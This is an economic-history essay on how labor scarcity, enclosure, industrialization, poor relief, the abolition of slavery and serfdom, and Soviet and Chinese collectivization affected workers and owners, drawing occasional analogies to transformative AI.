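The economist Evsey Domar argued that scarce labor can lead to serfdom rather than gains for workers. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969) starts from a country where good land is free. Any worker can farm for himself, so an employer has to pay him everything he could produce on his own farm, which leaves nothing for the employer. Landowners who do not work can then live off their estates only if the government stops workers from leaving. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and non-working landowners cannot all exist together, though any two of them can. The northern United States had free land and free farmers. The South had plenty of land and a planter class, and the planters relied on slaves.

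Russia was Domar's main case. Around 1550, its peasants were free to move. The conquest of the Volga region then opened up better land, and peasants left the center of the country in large numbers. The government needed soldiers but could not pay them out of taxes, so it gave them estates, which were worthless without people to work them. It gradually restricted peasants' movement, and by the middle of the seventeenth century they were serfs, as they remained until 1861.

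Domar admitted that his theory did not explain why serfdom failed to return in England after 1348, when land became plentiful compared with labor. A labor shortage lets workers demand more, but it also gives landowners more reason to bind them, and the theory does not predict which effect will prevail. Domar guessed that English landowners had lost tenants unequally and so could not unite behind strict controls.

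Brenner's main explanation was the conflict between lords and peasants. Population fell across Europe in the fourteenth century, yet by 1500 peasants in most of the west were free, while lords east of the Elbe, in Prussia and Poland, were imposing serfdom on what had been some of the freest peasants in Europe. In Catalonia the outcome was in doubt for decades. The assembly of landlords, clergy and town elites passed laws against peasant movement, and the peasants raised armies. The war ended in 1486 with a settlement that gave the peasants freedom and secure land.

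Brenner traced the difference largely to village organization. In western Germany, villagers had long managed common land together and defended it against lords. Many villages had won written charters and the right to elect their own magistrates. In the east, lords had founded many villages as colonies, with little common land, usually a single lord, and a headman who answered to him. Brenner doubted the older view that towns freed the peasants, because towns were small, controlled their own labor markets and seldom helped rural rebels.

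The amount of land per worker still mattered. Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* finds that, across 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757, lords on balance coerced labor more where land was plentiful relative to workers. Because Bohemia already had serfdom, this supports Domar on what lords want without contradicting Brenner on whether they get it. Labor scarcity gave English peasants an opportunity, and they could use it because their lords competed with each other and the state could not enforce its own laws. Labor-saving AI would make human labor less scarce, so workers would have to rely on political organization without the advantage English peasants had.

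### Enclosure by act of Parliament

English peasants won their freedom, but in Brenner's account they did not win the strong property rights that French peasants had over much of the land. English landlords could gradually combine small holdings into large farms and rent them to tenants who hired wage workers. But in 1750 more than a third of parishes still had open fields and commons, according to a Hoover Institution essay. Farmers in these parishes owned or rented strips scattered across several large fields, and villagers shared rights over the commons.

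Enclosure replaced this with compact private farms, usually fenced, and ended the common rights. Until the eighteenth century, landowners could enclose a whole parish only if all of them agreed, although many enclosed land piecemeal. Parliament then began to override objectors, and in practice it would approve an enclosure if the owners of about three-quarters of the land, measured by value, supported it. One large owner could therefore outvote dozens of small ones, and people who used the commons but owned no land had no vote.

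To enclose a parish, supporters drafted a bill, posted a notice on the church door on three summer Sundays, and petitioned Parliament. A committee of members checked the bill against a long list of rules. If it became law, a surveyor mapped the parish, and commissioners, usually three, heard claims and divided the land. Heldring and colleagues count 5,383 such acts. At Barton-upon-Humber, in Lincolnshire, three families owned 63% of the parish after enclosure.

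Small owners often lost even when they received a fair share of land. Enclosing land cost at least 12 pounds an acre on average, for legal work, surveying, roads and fences. A farmer with 20 acres might owe 240 pounds, nearly five times the farm's annual income. Small farmers could rarely borrow at the time, so many had to sell. People whose rights rested on habit fared worse, because they had to prove their claims to the commissioners, and some uses of the commons earned no compensation.

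Karl Marx called enclosure robbery. Most historians now find that commissioners were careful and seldom corrupt, but this answers only part of Marx's complaint, since a commissioner could apply the law honestly and still leave a cottager with nowhere to graze a cow. Historians have no count of deaths caused by enclosure. Its main harms were the loss of land, fuel and pasture, and greater dependence on employers.

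### How much did enclosure raise output?

If enclosure greatly increased the food supply, the people it harmed might at least have gained later as consumers and workers. Heldring and colleagues matched the enclosure acts to wheat yields recorded in surveys of the 1830s and to the value of more than eight million plots of land.

In a 2023 research brief, Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer report that parishes enclosed by Parliament had yields only about 3% higher than other parishes. But this simple comparison is partly between two kinds of enclosed parish, because in some of the others, owners had already enclosed much of their land by agreement. Those owners had little reason to petition Parliament, and their parishes already had many of the benefits of enclosure.

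To avoid this problem, the economists looked for something that made enclosure more likely but did not depend on a parish's own farming, and they used the committees in Parliament that considered enclosure bills. About a fifth of these bills failed, often over procedural rules. The committees consisted mostly of members from the surrounding area, and some committees were probably stricter than others. For each parish, the economists calculated the share of petitions from the 350 nearest parishes that had passed, which predicts whether the parish was enclosed. They then estimated how yields varied with the predicted likelihood of enclosure, allowing for soil, altitude and location.

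The estimated effect on the logarithm of wheat yield was 0.45, which the economists describe as a 45% increase, though the exact conversion is about 57%. The Gini coefficient for land value, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, rose by 0.22, compared with an average of 0.74.

The estimate applies to parishes whose decision to enclose depended on their chances in Parliament, and these parishes probably had the most to gain. For the average parish, Heldring and colleagues calculate an effect 75% to 78% smaller, or roughly 10%. The main estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.08 to 0.82. The result holds when they exclude up to about 100 of the nearest parishes from the pass rate, but it falls to zero when they exclude more. This could be because distant parishes faced different committees, or because the pass rate partly reflects local conditions that affected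 yields directly. The surveys also often missed newly enclosed land.

Earlier, the economic historian Robert Allen compared 231 farms that the agricultural writer Arthur Young visited between 1768 and 1770, and found no significant difference in productivity between open and enclosed villages. He later put the gain in wheat yields at 1.9%. Because rents rose on enclosure, Allen concluded that landlords had mainly taken income from their tenants. Michael Turner, another historian, put the gain in yields at around 25%. Heldring and colleagues doubt that Young's farms were a fair sample, and they think all such comparisons suffer from the same bias as their own 3% estimate. Allen's figures probably understate the benefit, but an average gain of about 10% is closer to his view than the headline number is. *Beyond enclosure*, a study of one family's estates in Shropshire, finds that farming there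 changed substantially with little sign of higher productivity, and attributes the change largely to how the indebted family managed its land.

Heldring and colleagues found more migration out of enclosed parishes than out of others. Migrants from enclosed parishes were also more likely to go to industrial areas, but once there, they were no more likely than other migrants to work in manufacturing. These findings partly support Marx's argument that enclosure created the factory workforce.

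Denmark enclosed its fields at about the same time but treated its farmers very differently. From 1781 a single landowner could demand consolidated land, so objectors had even less protection under Danish law than under Parliament's enclosure acts. But the Crown forbade landlords from absorbing peasant farms into their own, ended the rule tying young men to the estates where they were born, and lent tenants money to buy their holdings. By the early nineteenth century more than half of Danish farmers owned their farms. Cottagers did worse, because many lost access to common grazing and received only tiny plots. Denmark gained the efficiency of compact farms without handing most of the land to large owners, so England's distribution of land was a political choice rather than a technical requirement.

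### Engels' pause

Industrialization raised output faster than wages for about two generations. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Allen compared the best available series and found that output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

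In Allen's explanation, new machines and the growth of cities created a great demand for capital. Workers were too poor to save much, so the capital had to come from the profits of existing owners. Profits therefore took a larger share of national income, and the rate of profit about doubled between 1800 and 1840. Once owners had built up enough capital, each worker had more equipment, and wages grew along with productivity.

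The size of the pause in wage growth depends heavily on the price index. The economic historian Charles Feinstein, whose wage series Allen used, found that real wages rose very slowly until the 1850s. Gregory Clark, using building workers' wages and different prices, found considerably faster growth. Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf argue that laborers' working year lengthened, so daily wages understate annual income, although extra income is a smaller improvement when people must work more days to earn it. Other historians blame the long wars with France, poor harvests, tariffs on grain, or a population that doubled between 1801 and 1851. Each of these could have held wages down without any new technology.

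Wages are also an incomplete measure of what people endured. Edwin Chadwick's 1842 report on sanitary conditions gave the average age at death in laborers' families as 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. Those averages are low mainly because so many children died, but the gap between town and country was real.

Engels' pause, often cited as a precedent for AI, shows that a country can grow richer for decades while most workers gain little. It is a weaker guide to how such a period ends. Wages in Britain recovered because people still had to run the new machines, so owners with more capital wanted more workers. With transformative AI, more capital need not create any demand for labor.

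### The Luddites and the Swing riots

Some workers lost far more than the average suggests. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820, and power looms cut their earnings by more than half before the trade largely disappeared. The best-known resistance began in 1811 among framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, who claimed to follow a mythical Ned Ludd. They had used frames for generations, but objected to employers who used wide frames to make cheap, shoddy stockings, hired untrained workers and cut pay. In Yorkshire, by contrast, skilled cloth finishers attacked machines that replaced them. Parliament made frame breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent some 12,000 troops, and the authorities at York hanged seventeen men in January 1813.

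The Swing riots of 1830 were larger and mostly rural. Farm laborers across southern and eastern England wrecked threshing machines, burned hayricks and demanded higher pay, often in letters signed "Captain Swing". Threshing grain by hand had been their main winter work, and families without common rights had little else to live on until spring. Courts sentenced 252 people to death, of whom 19 were executed. The government also transported about 480 people to Australia.

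*Rage Against the Machines* (2020), by Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, tests how far threshing machines were to blame for the riots. The paper uses newspaper advertisements for farm sales to locate the machines, and finds more riots in parishes that had them. Because farmers might have bought machines where relations with laborers were already bad, the paper also compares parishes by soil type. Heavy soils suited wheat, the crop that farmers most often threshed by machine, and parishes with more of this soil had both more machines and more riots. The machines led to less unrest where laborers could find other work nearby, and to more where enclosure had taken place. The enclosure result is the most direct evidence that losing the commons made people more vulnerable to losing wages.

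The riots also had a political effect. The general elections of 1830 and 1831 fell on either side of the main wave of riots, and the second was largely about whether to reform Parliament. *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, a 2015 study by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of 244 English constituencies and found that reformers won a larger share of seats where there had been more riots nearby. The voters were few and mostly prosperous, and Aidt and Franck conclude that seeing the violence up close persuaded them to support reform. This finding fits theories in which elites extend the vote to prevent revolution.

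The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many middle-class men but not to the laborers who had rioted. Most farm laborers had to wait until 1884. Threshing machines spread more slowly in the south after 1830, so the riots may have protected some winter work for a time.

### From Speenhamland to the New Poor Law

Poor relief was the one legal claim left to people who could not live on their wages. Under the Poor Law of 1601, every parish had to support its poor out of a tax on local property. In May 1795, after a bad harvest in wartime, Berkshire magistrates met at Speenhamland and set a scale that tied relief to the price of bread. When a large loaf cost 1 shilling, a man should have 3 shillings a week for himself and 1 shilling and 6 pence for his wife and for each child. If his family earned less, the parish would make up the difference. A couple with two children was therefore guaranteed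 7 shillings and 6 pence a week. If the loaf rose to 1 shilling and 4 pence, their minimum rose to 9 shillings and 6 pence, so a 33% increase in the price of bread raised it by 27%.

In *The Great Transformation*, Polanyi treated Speenhamland as the last attempt to stop labor from becoming a commodity. He thought it did great harm. Employers could pay almost nothing because the parish would cover the rest, and laborers had little reason to work well because their wages did not affect their income. Laws against unions, in force from 1799 to 1824, kept them from bargaining for more. In Polanyi's view, England had no real labor market until Parliament abolished the system in 1834, and the shock led workers to organize in self-defense.

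A royal commission had reached a similar view of the harm, though with much less sympathy for the laborers. In its 1834 report, it blamed relief for idleness, low wages and large families. Parliament passed the New Poor Law that year. The law grouped parishes into unions and was meant to limit help for able-bodied people to workhouses, where conditions would be worse than those of the poorest independent laborer. Many unions kept paying some relief outside the workhouse, but total spending on relief in England and Wales fell from about 6.3 million pounds in 1834 to 4 million in 1837.

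Later research has undermined the commission's case and much of Polanyi's. The economist Mark Blaug argued in 1963 that wage supplements were a response to low pay and seasonal unemployment, not their cause. George Boyer showed in *An Economic History of the English Poor Law* that the large farmers who dominated many parishes found relief useful because it kept laborers in the village through the winter, ready for the harvest, while other taxpayers shared the cost. Such supplements can therefore subsidize employers as well as workers. Few parishes seem to have followed the Berkshire scale closely for long, so Speenhamland was never the uniform national guarantee that Polanyi's account implies.

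Gregory Clark and Marianne Page's 2019 paper, *Welfare Reform, 1834*, compares parishes that had given widely different amounts of relief to test whether the reform brought the economic gains its supporters had promised. If generous relief had discouraged work and reduced output, the parishes that had paid most should have improved most when the law forced them to cut back. Clark and Page found no sign of this, and no evidence for the other social costs that economists of the time had blamed on the old system. The reform saved money for people who paid the poor tax, chiefly landowners and farmers, and poor families bore the loss.

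## The abolition of slavery and serfdom, and who was compensated

Slavery formally ended in most of the British Empire in August 1834, the month the New Poor Law passed. A slaveholder had a legal claim on everything another person could produce. A Russian serf-owner could demand labor or payments from peasants who had no right to leave. Abolishing these claims freed the people bound by them but took a valuable asset from the owners, so every government that did so had to decide who would bear the loss.

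### British compensation and apprenticeship

Parliament passed the abolition act on August 28, 1833. It covered more than 800,000 enslaved people, who received nothing, and granted their owners 20 million pounds. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes this payment as part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition. The sum was about 40% of the Treasury's annual income, or 5% of GDP, according to the Tax Justice Network (2020), a campaign group. It was more than three times what England and Wales spent on poor relief in 1834. The government borrowed the money, and taxpayers finished repaying the debt in 2015. Britain had no income tax in the 1830s and relied heavily on duties on goods such as tea, sugar and tobacco, so poor households helped to pay the slaveholders.

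Officials valued the slaves at about 45 million pounds, so the cash covered less than half of their value. Unpaid labor made up part of the rest. In most colonies every freed person over the age of six became an "apprentice", who had to work up to 45 hours a week for the former owner without wages. Under the act, apprenticeship would end in 1840 for field workers and in 1838 for others. Apprentices protested, abolitionists in Britain took up their cause, and the colonies released all of them on August 1, 1838.

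Owners could soon turn their compensation into other investments. The government paid about 5 million of the 20 million pounds in its own stock. Bennett and Anson (2025) found in *The compensation agency business* that 27 agents handled about two-thirds of the transactions. By 1844 almost none of the 3.4 million pounds of stock that Anson and Bennett traced still belonged to the people who had been awarded or had collected it. A planter who expected sugar to decline could move the money out of the colonies, an option the freed workers did not have.

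### Haiti's indemnity

In Haiti, the freed people had to compensate the owners. About 500,000 people were enslaved in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, the richest in the Americas, when they rose in revolt in 1791. France abolished slavery in 1794, but Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to regain control, and the colony defeated it and declared independence as Haiti in 1804. Estimates of the deaths are rough, but many historians think well over 100,000 Black Haitians died, along with tens of thousands of French soldiers, most of them from yellow fever.

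In 1825 King Charles X of France sent a squadron of warships to Haiti with an offer to recognize its independence if it paid 150 million francs to the former colonists and halved its customs duties on French trade. Haiti's president, Jean-Pierre Boyer, accepted. Based on figures from the nineteenth-century Haitian historian Beaubrun Ardouin, the first of five yearly installments was about six times the government's annual revenue. Haiti had to borrow 30 million francs from French bankers to pay it, and the bankers kept 6 million in fees.

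France reduced the total to 90 million francs in 1838, but Haitians were still paying for the indemnity and its loans in the 1880s, largely through taxes on coffee that small farmers grew. In 1826 Boyer issued a Rural Code that bound farm workers to estates to increase exports, but many ignored it and kept to their own plots. The indemnity took money from a poor government for two generations and contributed to Haiti's later poverty, as did the wartime destruction of the plantations and other countries' slowness to recognize the new state.

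### Emancipation in the United States

The United States ended slavery through a war that killed between 620,000 and 750,000 soldiers, around 2% of the population. Many civilians also died, including freed people who caught diseases in crowded army camps. Nearly four million people gained their freedom.

American slaveholders received no compensation, except in Washington, DC, where Congress paid them an average of up to $300 for each person freed in 1862. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) cites an estimate by the economist Claudia Goldin that slaves were worth $2.7 billion in 1860, more than half of a year's GDP. Claims on enslaved people made up about half of Southern wealth, although only 21% of white Southern households owned slaves.

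Most freed people received no land either. In January 1865 General William Sherman set aside coastal land in South Carolina, Georgia and Florida for plots of up to 40 acres, and about 40,000 freed people settled there. President Andrew Johnson, who had at first talked of confiscating large estates, returned most of this land to its former owners. By 1866 a wider redistribution had become unlikely.

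Planters wanted to keep their estates whole and work them with gangs of laborers, while freed people wanted farms of their own. Many freed people refused to sign contracts and withheld their labor. Southern legislatures responded with "Black Codes", laws that restricted where Black workers could go and how they could bargain, and the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups terrorized freed people. The conflict led to sharecropping, in which each family farmed a separate plot and gave the landowner part of the crop. The historian Jonathan Wiener called the end of gang labor a major concession to the freed people. In the five main cotton states, farms of 500 acres or more held a third of the land in 1860 and 11% in 1870.

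The South's farm output per person fell by nearly 40% over the same decade. This was partly because freed people worked fewer hours than their owners had forced them to work, a gain for them that output figures don't measure.

### How slaveholding families recovered

Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38% at the median and by 75% at the 90th percentile. To find out whether slaveholders' descendants stayed poorer, Ager and colleagues compared households that had been equally rich in 1860 but had held different amounts of their wealth in slaves, and used census records to follow their sons to 1900 and their grandsons to 1940. Because they could match only some households directly to the 1860 list of slaveholders, they also estimated slaveholding from surnames. Families named Barksdale, for example, might typically have owned more slaves than families named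 Bentley in the same county.

In 1870, families that had held more slaves were clearly poorer than families that had once been equally wealthy. In the version published in 2021, Ager and colleagues report that the sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900 and the grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. Skills and business ability do not seem to explain the recovery. Marriage probably helped, since slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families that had lost less.

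The sons recovered relative to other white Southerners, but the whole region had fallen far behind the North. The evidence for their recovery is also indirect, because the census stopped asking about wealth after 1870. The economists estimated it from each man's occupation and location, which would hide differences between, say, two farmers in the same county. But the same method detected the fathers' losses in 1870, so it is unlikely to have missed a large gap among the sons.

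### Russia's redemption payments

Russia's defeat in the Crimean War (1853–1856) convinced Tsar Alexander II that the country had fallen behind, and he feared a peasant revolution. In 1861 he freed more than 20 million serfs, about a quarter of the population. They could now marry, trade and own property without a lord's permission, but they had to buy the land they farmed.

*The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2017) describes how peasants bought their land. A charter first fixed the size of each village's allotment and the rent peasants owed. The landlord and the village commune then negotiated a sale. The state lent the peasants 80% of the price, which they repaid in fixed yearly amounts over 49 years. If the landlord had mortgaged the estate to a state bank, the government deducted the debt from what it paid him. Nobles had mortgaged about two-thirds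 of all serfs by 1859, so many lost much of the money to these deductions.

Peasants could instead take a quarter of the maximum allotment for free, if the landlord agreed, but it was often too little to live on. The whole commune was responsible for the debt, and a member could not leave without paying off his share. About 15% of former serfs still had no purchase contract in 1881, when the government made redemption compulsory. The government reduced the payments in the 1880s as arrears grew, and cancelled them from 1907, after the revolution of 1905. Under the original terms, the last villages would have paid until about 1931.

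### What emancipation did for output and health

Markevich and Zhuravskaya compared provinces where serfs had made up a large share of the rural population with provinces where most peasants were already formally free, before and after 1861. In simplified form, their equation is

outcome = α · (serf share × after 1861) + province effect + year effect + province trend + controls + error

The province effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes changes that affected the whole empire. The trend lets each province grow at its own rate, so α measures only how much larger the break from that trend was where there had been more serfs.

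Serfdom was not randomly distributed, so the economists also used the effects of an earlier policy. Catherine the Great took over the Church's lands in 1764 and turned its serfs into state peasants. A century later, places where monasteries had owned many serfs had fewer privately owned serfs, for a reason that had little to do with how their farms would perform after 1861.

The American Economic Association's *This land is my land* (2018) summarizes published estimates that the abolition of serfdom raised Russia's GDP by 17.7% in the second half of the nineteenth century, with gains of 16% in agriculture and 37% in industry. Children born to former serfs after emancipation were 0.78 centimeters taller as adults than they would have been under serfdom, a sign of better nutrition. Three-quarters of the gain came within ten years.

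Markevich and Zhuravskaya's main explanation is that landlords could no longer raise their demands. Under serfdom, peasants who brought in a large harvest could expect a higher charge the next year, so they had an incentive to produce less than they could. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Once the law fixed the charge, a family kept whatever extra it grew.

These figures compare Russia with an estimate of what would have happened without the reform. *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich 2024) reports that actual GDP per person hardly rose in the first three decades after 1861. Both findings can be right, but comparisons between provinces cannot detect anything that held back the whole empire. The evidence that former serf provinces gained on the others is therefore stronger than the evidence for a national gain of 17.7%.

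### Does paying incumbents buy peace?

The contrast between Britain and the United States is the best argument for compensation. Parliament paid West Indian slaveholders and they accepted abolition, while American slaveholders, who expected to lose everything, fought. Russia's nobles could also be dangerous. In 1801 a group of them murdered Tsar Paul I, partly because he had ordered landlords to allot their serfs a minimum amount of land. When the state freed the serfs in 1861, it arranged for nobles to be paid for land, and they did not revolt.

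But American slaveholders had turned down compensation, which moderate abolitionists proposed many times before the war. Ager and colleagues suggest that owners may have been holding out for a better offer, which would have made sense in the 1850s, when slave prices more than doubled. Compensation would also have cost about ten times as much, relative to the size of the economy, as it did in Britain. A government that hoped to buy out the owners of AI systems would face a similar problem if it waited until those systems had become the country's most valuable assets.

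The slaveholders also differed in power. West Indian planters were a small group who depended on British troops, and a rebellion by tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica at the end of 1831 had reminded them of this. American slaveholders controlled state governments and could raise armies. The money probably made British abolition come sooner and with less obstruction, but the planters had little choice about accepting abolition because they could not have won a war.

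Compensation can also anger the people who have to pay for it. Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015), in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, counted 3,615 peasant disturbances in 45 Russian provinces between 1851 and 1871. In 1861 and 1862, refusals to work, pay or accept the terms of emancipation rose by 720% from the previous decade among the serfs it covered. Peasants on state land, whom it did not cover, showed no such increase. Thefts and violence also rose, and the army used more than 80 regiments to restore order.

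The records come from Soviet historians who were looking for class struggle, and officials reported more often to the tsar in those years. The increase remains large when Finkel and colleagues use only political police files, so changes in reporting are unlikely to explain it.

Most of the anger was about how landlords carried out the reform. The government had too few officials and surveyors to carry it out itself, so it let landlords draft the charters. Many kept the best soil for themselves or cut the peasants' existing plots. Peasants had refused or failed to sign about half of the 73,195 charters in force at the start of 1863. Local arbitrators, themselves nobles, were supposed to prevent abuses, but those who tried often faced threats. The novelist Leo Tolstoy, who served as an arbitrator, wrote, "They want to thrash me and bring me to court."

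Disturbances were most common where the soil was fertile and where communes were used to organizing work together. After 1862, refusals fell about a fifth below their earlier level, though the incidents were larger. Finkel and Gehlbach's *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States* describes similar unrest after revolutionary France abolished feudal dues. On this evidence, payment can keep incumbents from blocking a reform, but a government that charges the reform's supposed beneficiaries and lets the incumbents set the terms is likely to face resistance from below.

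### Does freedom without assets leave people dependent?

The clearest case for this claim is Russia's Baltic provinces, where the government freed the serfs without land between 1816 and 1819, and they remained dependent on their former lords as hired laborers. Many sharecroppers in the American South were also in a weak position, because states gave landowners first claim on an indebted tenant's crop and passed vagrancy laws that made it risky to leave one employer before finding another. In the British West Indies, most freed people in Barbados had to go on working for the planters, who owned nearly all the land, while many in Jamaica, which had unused land in the hills, bought or occupied small plots and left the plantations. This fits Domar's argument that employers have little hold over workers who can farm for themselves.

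Legal freedom alone brought real gains. In Russia, emancipation itself raised grain yields, but the land reform that followed cancelled almost half of that gain. American planters also had to offer workers better terms than slavery, because the new laws never fully stopped them from moving.

The Russian result is limited evidence against giving people assets, because peasants had to pay for their land and in many communes could not be sure of keeping it. Those communes periodically redistributed plots among households, so a family had little reason to improve a field that might soon go to a neighbor. The land reform did no such harm where communes let families keep their plots permanently. The Russian case is evidence about insecure, indebted ownership, and none of these cases shows what would have happened if a government had given freed people secure land without charge.

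A single gift of property may not have been enough. Ager and colleagues cite a study of Georgia's 1832 land lottery, which found that families who won valuable land did not pass the gain on to their children. Slaveholders' families lost a fortune but regained their position within a generation or two. They still had most of their land, their connections and their influence over state law. Freed people in the South had the vote for a time, and Black officeholders had some effect during the 1870s, but by the early twentieth century Southern states had taken the vote from most Black citizens. Throughout, freed people could withhold work that landowners needed, and this won them the family plots of sharecropping even after land reform had failed.

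## From markets to central planning in the Soviet Union and China

Russia's government cancelled the former serfs' redemption payments in 1907. Ten years later a revolution overthrew it, and by the early 1930s a new state controlled the land, the factories and the grain trade. China's Communists took similar control in the 1950s. Both countries adopted a planned economy, in which the state sets output targets, assigns inputs and fixes most prices. Within a few years of collectivization, famine killed millions in both countries.

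### War, revolution and war communism

The First World War triggered the change in Russia. The army drafted millions of peasants, and farmers planted less land. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report that the peasants who remained moved labor from private farms to communal ones, which sold less of their grain, and that the resulting food shortages in the cities set off the unrest that brought down the tsar in February 1917. The Bolsheviks, a radical socialist party led by Vladimir Lenin, seized power that October without majority support. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) reports that they won 24% of the vote in the November election, against 39% for the Socialist Revolutionaries, the main peasant party.

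Output fell by almost 40% in the year after the revolution, mostly in sectors that the government had nationalized. Civil war followed, and the government adopted emergency policies later known as war communism. It banned most private trade in food, took whatever grain it judged surplus, and rationed food in the cities. It also printed so much money that the ruble lost nearly all its value, and factories came to pay workers largely in goods. Some Bolsheviks welcomed the move away from money. Yuri Larin, who helped organize the state planning committee, Gosplan, in 1921, wanted the state to abolish money and distribute goods and services directly, according to *The beginnings of the Soviet encyclopedia* (2016).

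Requisitioning left peasants with little reason to grow more than their families ate. By 1921 they were sowing about 35% less land than in 1916, and GDP per person was 63% below its 1913 level. A drought that year helped turn the shortage into a famine that killed about five million people, most of them in the Volga region. War also contributed, and nobody has convincingly separated the effects of war, drought and requisitioning.

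Lenin retreated in 1921, after peasant uprisings and a mutiny at the Kronstadt naval base. Under his New Economic Policy, or NEP, peasants paid a fixed tax and could sell the rest of their harvest, and small businesses could operate again. The state kept large industry, the banks and foreign trade. The economy recovered quickly, though GDP per person was still slightly below its prewar level in 1928. Most Russians were peasants who still had land and knew how to farm it, so the old distribution channel revived as soon as the government allowed it.

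### Collectivization

The second change came in peacetime. Joseph Stalin, who dominated the leadership by 1928, wanted to industrialize quickly, and he needed grain to feed factory workers and to export in exchange for machinery. The state paid low prices for grain, and when peasants responded by selling less in the winter of 1927–28, officials went back to seizing it. Collective farms offered a more permanent solution, because officials could take the state's share from a few hundred thousand farms much more easily than they could bargain with some 25 million households.

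Forced collectivization began in late 1929. By the summer of 1932 more than 60% of Soviet rural households, and almost 70% in Ukraine, belonged to collective farms. Most Soviet peasants therefore lost control of their land in less than three years, whereas English villagers had lost their customary rights over centuries. Many Soviet families slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over. The government deported about 2.5 million people as *kulaks*, its term for richer peasants. That total includes later deportations from territories the government annexed in the 1940s.

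### How a plan worked

A plan started from political priorities, such as how much steel the country should make. Gosplan turned these into output targets, which ministries divided among their enterprises. To check that the targets were consistent, planners drew up a material balance for each important good, in physical units:

output + imports + stocks used up = deliveries to industry + investment + household supply + exports + additions to stocks

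If a plan raised steel output by a million tons, and each ton took 1.5 tons of coal, coal would be 1.5 million tons short. Planners could raise the coal target, but the mines would then need more steel, timber and railway wagons, each with its own balance. Working by hand, planners seldom followed this chain very far. They more often ordered the steelworks to use less coal per ton, or cut deliveries to low-priority users, such as makers of consumer goods.

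Archival research has shown that Soviet planning was looser than it looked. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report that final plans often came out late or not at all, that sector plans contradicted each other, and that central planning covered only a limited number of products. Officials corrected the plans as they went along. A study of every vehicle request that reached the center in 1933 found that political favors explained the decisions better than economic planning did.

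State enterprises used two kinds of money, bank transfers for materials and cash for wages. Managers could not use their bank credit to pay workers more than the plan prescribed. They had little reason to economize on materials because the state covered their enterprises' losses, which the economist János Kornai called a soft budget constraint, while households could spend only what they had.

Wages therefore remained the main way Soviet city families got their share of goods under planning. Workers spent their pay in state shops at fixed prices. From 1929 to 1935, and again during the Second World War, ration cards also limited what they could buy, with larger rations for workers in favored industries. At other times shops often ran out of goods and people waited in line, so they could rely less on money to get goods than people can in a market economy.

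Wages also continued to direct people to jobs. In wartime, workers left for better offers more often than the government wanted, so in 1940 it made quitting without permission a crime. Courts convicted about 13 million people under the labor edicts of 1940 and 1941 and the war decrees. Most were sentenced to fines or compulsory work at reduced pay. Soviet workers had no independent unions and could not legally strike, so changing jobs had been their main source of bargaining power.

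Collective farmers usually received no regular wage. The farm first delivered its quota to the state at a low price. The state resold the grain for much more and spent most of the difference on industry. Members then shared what was left according to the days they had worked. They bore most of the risk of a bad harvest, because the state took its share first.

### The Soviet famine of 1931 to 1933

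Estimates of deaths in the famine range from 5 million to 10.8 million. Between 2.6 million and 3.9 million people died in Ukraine. Kazakhstan lost 1 million to 1.5 million people, mostly Kazakhs, a larger share of its population than any other republic lost. The estimates differ mainly because officials failed to register many deaths.

Markevich and colleagues estimate that Ukraine's grain harvest fell from 23.2 million tons in 1930 to 9.1 million in 1932. The state took 4.2 million tons of the 1932 harvest, leaving each rural Ukrainian about half a kilogram of grain a day, against an estimated need of 0.78 kilograms. If it had taken only enough to feed Ukraine's own towns, people in Ukraine would have averaged 0.79 kilograms a day, and the other republics had enough grain without Ukraine's. Spoilage and other losses could have erased the margin of 0.01 kilograms, but the estimated need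 is enough for people to work, which is more than they need to survive.

The government knew that people were starving in 1931 and did not lower procurement. In January 1933 it closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop peasants from leaving. The aid it sent to Ukraine in 1932 came to about 15 grams per person per day.

Historians disagree about why Ukraine suffered so much in the famine. Robert Conquest and Anne Applebaum have argued that the Soviet government used it as a weapon against Ukrainians. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft blame bad weather and demands for grain that fell hardest on farming regions, without singling out Ukrainians. No one has found a document in which Stalin ordered a famine.

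To test these views, Markevich and colleagues compared 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus before, during and after the famine. In simplified form, their equation is

deaths next year = β · (Ukrainian share × 1932) + γ · (grain per person × 1932) + province effect + year effect + controls + error

Provinces that grew less grain did not have higher death rates, as they would have if a poor harvest explained the deaths. Among provinces with similar weather and town populations, one inhabited entirely by Ukrainians would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than one with no Ukrainians. The state also took more grain from provinces with more Ukrainians when harvests were the same, which accounts for about half of the difference in deaths.

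Nineteen provinces are a small sample, and they do not include Kazakhstan. Ukrainians also resisted collectivization more than others did, so the state may have been punishing resistance rather than ethnicity. Collectivization probably raised the death toll. Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine*, an article on this research, reports that within Ukraine, districts that were more collectivized had higher mortality than others with similar land and weather. Another famine killed between 1 million and 1.5 million Soviet people after the Second World War.

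### Land reform and collectivization in China

In China too, war destroyed the old state. Japan invaded in the 1930s, and in 1949 the Communists won the civil war that followed. By the early 1950s their land reform had taken land from landlords and some richer farmers, without compensation, and given it to roughly 300 million peasants. Party workers organized village meetings where tenants accused their landlords. Crowds beat many landlords to death, and officials had others shot. Estimates of the number killed range from several hundred thousand to several million, and many historians put it at one to two million. The estimates vary because local records are poor and the killings overlapped with a separate campaign against political opponents.

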